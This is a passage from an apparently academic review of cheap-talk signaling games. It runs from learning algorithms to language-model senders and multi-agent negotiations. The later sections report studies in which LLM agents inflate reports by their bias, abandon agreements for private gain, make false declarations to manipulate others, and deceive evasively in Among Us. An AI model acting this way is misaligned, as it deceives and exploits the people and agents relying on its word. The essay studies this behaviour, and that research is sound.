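The result is different when interests conflict. Once the bias b exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), learning has zero probability of settling on any equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that every equilibrium at such a bias lumps some states together, which leaves the sender with spare messages. Using these as exact synonyms is unstable, because learning amplifies any small difference between synonyms. If the sender leaves them unused, they appear only in random trials, so they carry no information and the receiver answers them with about 0.5.

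That answer gives the sender a reason to use an unused message. In the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.12, the receiver's actions are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at 0.38 wants 0.50, and an unused message gets it almost exactly that. Standard theory avoids the problem by letting the receiver interpret an unused message in whatever way keeps the equilibrium stable.

In simulations at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the sender used one or more fixed messages for the highest states, while its code for the lower states went round in a cycle. With b = 0.1, the cycle works roughly like this:

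1. The sender starts with a separate message for each low state. In state 0.20 it wants the action 0.30, so it learns to send the message for 0.30.
2. That message now covers both states, and the receiver's answer to it falls to 0.25. In state 0.30 the sender wants 0.40, so it moves to a message from higher up.
3. As the states move up, the lowest message falls out of use. Only random trials still produce it, so the receiver answers about 0.5.
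4. In a state near 0.40, the sender wants about 0.50 and picks up the abandoned message. The message now means "about 0.40", and lower states begin to imitate it in turn.

Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator". The code never stops changing, but at any moment most of the lower states have fairly distinct messages. Both sides did better on average than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

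The main discovery is how much information gets through. It is less surprising that both sides gained, because the receiver always answers with the average state, which makes the sender's expected loss equal to the receiver's loss plus b², just as in equilibrium. Anything that helps the receiver therefore helps the sender equally, and neither can end up worse off than with no communication. In the circle game, by contrast, a well-informed receiver could leave the sender worse off.

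This result is also relevant to Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative protocol won't survive training unless it is an equilibrium. Here the agents keep communicating even though no single protocol survives, and their communication does better than the best equilibrium. Wagner's 2012 proof is a precedent, but it covers zero-sum games, where the information can't benefit both sides.

The proofs also cover a receiver that has to learn, as long as it learns faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Slow adaptation could also explain why communication in the circle game broke down at b = 120, since both networks had to learn.

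### Two learners can also settle down

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both the sender and the receiver learn. Their main version had six states, six messages and eleven possible actions, and they ran 1,000 simulations at each level of bias. The agents experimented less over time, and play nearly always converged to an equilibrium.

The agents shared steadily less information as the bias rose, and they revealed everything only when it was almost zero. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended in either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Extra messages made no real difference to the result, and longer experimentation brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium. So simple learners can find the informative equilibria that economists expected, without a common language or a receiver that knows the sender's strategy.

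Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled when Calvano and colleagues' sender couldn't, probably because of how the receivers answered unused messages. Condorelli and Furlan observe that their receiver learned to answer these messages in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them. Once experimentation faded, nothing disturbed those answers. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the random trials never stop, so the receiver keeps answering about 0.5. If this explanation is right, a system that developers train once and then freeze should look more like an equilibrium, while one that keeps adapting to its users should look more like Calvano and colleagues' model.

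When Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than under babbling and the sender did better, which they can't convincingly explain. The receiver could have avoided the loss by ignoring every message. This is manipulation in Noukhovitch and colleagues' sense, although in the circle game the receiver was usually the one who gained.

In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) found that the link they had seen earlier between common interest and informative equilibria also holds in a model of evolution. Common interest strongly predicted how much information passed, though again there were rare cases where a lot passed despite almost no common interest.

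### Language models reveal more than the theory predicts

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender. They told each model the state and the model's own bias and payoff rule, then asked for one short message to the receiver. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and some stressed accuracy and honesty. The full study covered eight models and 39,569 calls, including later tests in which the models got hints about the equilibrium.

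The table shows how much information the messages carried without hints. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

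The information conveyed fell as the bias grew but stayed far above the equilibrium level. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias instead of dividing the states into intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum, so even the prompts that stressed honesty must have produced mostly inflated numbers.

If every message followed this rule exactly, the receiver could subtract the bias and lose no information, so something else must have caused the drop to 0.815. Some messages may not have followed the rule, or some models may have capped their reports at 1, which would give every state above 0.88 the same message when b = 0.12.

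People also reveal more than the theory predicts, which economists call overcommunication. Hasani Balyani and colleagues compare their models with a 2006 laboratory experiment by Cai and Wang, whose subjects sent less information as interests diverged but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The similarity doesn't show that people and models overcommunicate for the same reason.

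The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure, fitted afterwards to each model's own messages. If a model always exaggerated by adding 0.12, the procedure could detect this and subtract it. A sender facing such a receiver doesn't benefit from being vague, because it loses less by revealing everything than it would in the equilibrium. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would become vague if they benefited from it.

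Some of the models could have produced the equilibrium messages. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated one. The formula is probably in the training data, so the stronger models may have recalled it instead of working it out. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

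Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can play strategically but aren't inclined to. That conclusion seems doubtful, because adding the bias is itself strategic. If the receiver believes whatever number it reads, the sender's best message is the true value plus the bias. The prompts didn't mention that the receiver would correct for exaggeration, so the models may have been playing well against a trusting receiver.

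The researchers prompted these models but didn't train them in the game. A model that received thousands of rounds of feedback might behave quite differently, as the learning algorithms did. Developers have since released newer models.

### A false message can be informative

If the state is 0.50 and the sender's bias is 0.12, the typical message is "0.62". A calibrated receiver, which knows how the sender uses numbers, subtracts 0.12 and recovers the exact state. A literal receiver chooses 0.62, which is off by 0.12 and is the action the sender wanted.

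So the same message can be fully informative and still mislead someone. Whether it is truthful depends on what it means. "The state is 0.62" would be false, but a bare "0.62" could also be a recommendation to choose 0.62, which expresses what the sender wants without making a false claim about the state.

Even the literal receiver does better with a message than without one. Its squared error is 0.0144, compared with about 0.083 if it always chose 0.5. It would do better to ignore such a sender only once the bias reached about 0.3. At b = 0.12, a false statement can therefore leave both sides better off than no statement, though only the sender gets everything it wants.

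This distinction can't arise in the circle game. A network's token number 17 means only what the sender uses it to mean, so it can't be literally false. Using it for a different angle changes the code but isn't a lie. An English sentence has a meaning that the sender didn't choose and that a reader will normally assume. This makes it easier to start communicating, but also makes it possible to deceive readers who haven't learned the sender's habits.

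How informative a message is in practice depends on its reader, and real readers are probably somewhere between the two receivers. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too heavily. Software can make similar mistakes. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' original decoder read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "0.51" as the number 0.51, then put both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5's messages with hints received an information score of 0.170 from this decoder, and the same messages received 0.540 from a corrected one.

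### When language models talk to each other

Unlike a fitted decoder, both agents in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had goals. The agents were language models, each with private projects that needed particular mixes of shared resources, such as three wood and two stone for 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both earned nothing. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and ran 720 four-round games with communication.

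In the most competitive games, talk raised the pair's joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the maximum. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, it rose from 56.8% to 87.2%. The larger gain under competition is consistent with the Crawford-Sobel model, because these agents had a strong shared interest in avoiding orders that clashed. Talk raised the share of competitive rounds without a clash from 21.8% to 69.5%.

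The joint reward shows that talk helped the pair but, like the summed loss in the circle game, it doesn't show how evenly the two agents shared the gain. In the most competitive games, either agent could earn about as much by taking the whole pool as the two could earn together at best, so the pair could score close to 100% even if one agent took everything. The agents could have shared by taking turns, but the higher earner changed in only 16.3% of consecutive rounds.

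Comparing models that can communicate with models that cannot may also mislead. Lorè and colleagues had four small language models play four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always earns more in a single round by defecting. Letting the models send one non-binding sentence before each round raised their average payoffs in all four games. But without messages, two of the models switched action in more than 90% of rounds, even in games where one action was always better. Some of the benefit probably came from correcting this odd behaviour, which has little to do with sharing information.

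The agents also broke some of the agreements they made by talking. Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge the rounds, and it found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of those where the orders clashed. Some agents proposed a split, got the other side to accept it, and then switched to a plan that earned them more. Others seem to have forgotten their own proposal, since they worked out a new order in their private notes without mentioning it. Showing both agents each other's projects barely changed the rate in the pair that the researchers tested, from 14.8% to 13.8%. These figures don't show how often agents lied, because they don't separate agents that never meant to keep an agreement from those that forgot it.

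In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a model received the other players' announcements, for example that three of them would catch five fish each. The paper counts a lie whenever the model's action differed from its own announcement, and sorts the lies by who gained, with separate categories for selfish lies and for ones that benefited everyone. A judge rated how aware of the deception the model seemed in its written reasoning. The paper finds that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest.

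In the resource game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), letting agents declare their intentions helped the group use its resources more sustainably, even though agents also made false declarations to manipulate their neighbours. They almost never engaged in "backstabbing", described in the paper as the worst kind of lie.

Agents can also mislead without saying anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the crew. The impostors' deceptive speech was mostly evasive or ambiguous, with few outright lies, and it gave them no consistent advantage. Counting only false statements would make these impostors seem fairly honest. The same measure could class a sender that always adds 0.12 to the true value as a constant liar, even though a receiver that knows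 about this habit can learn almost everything from its messages.
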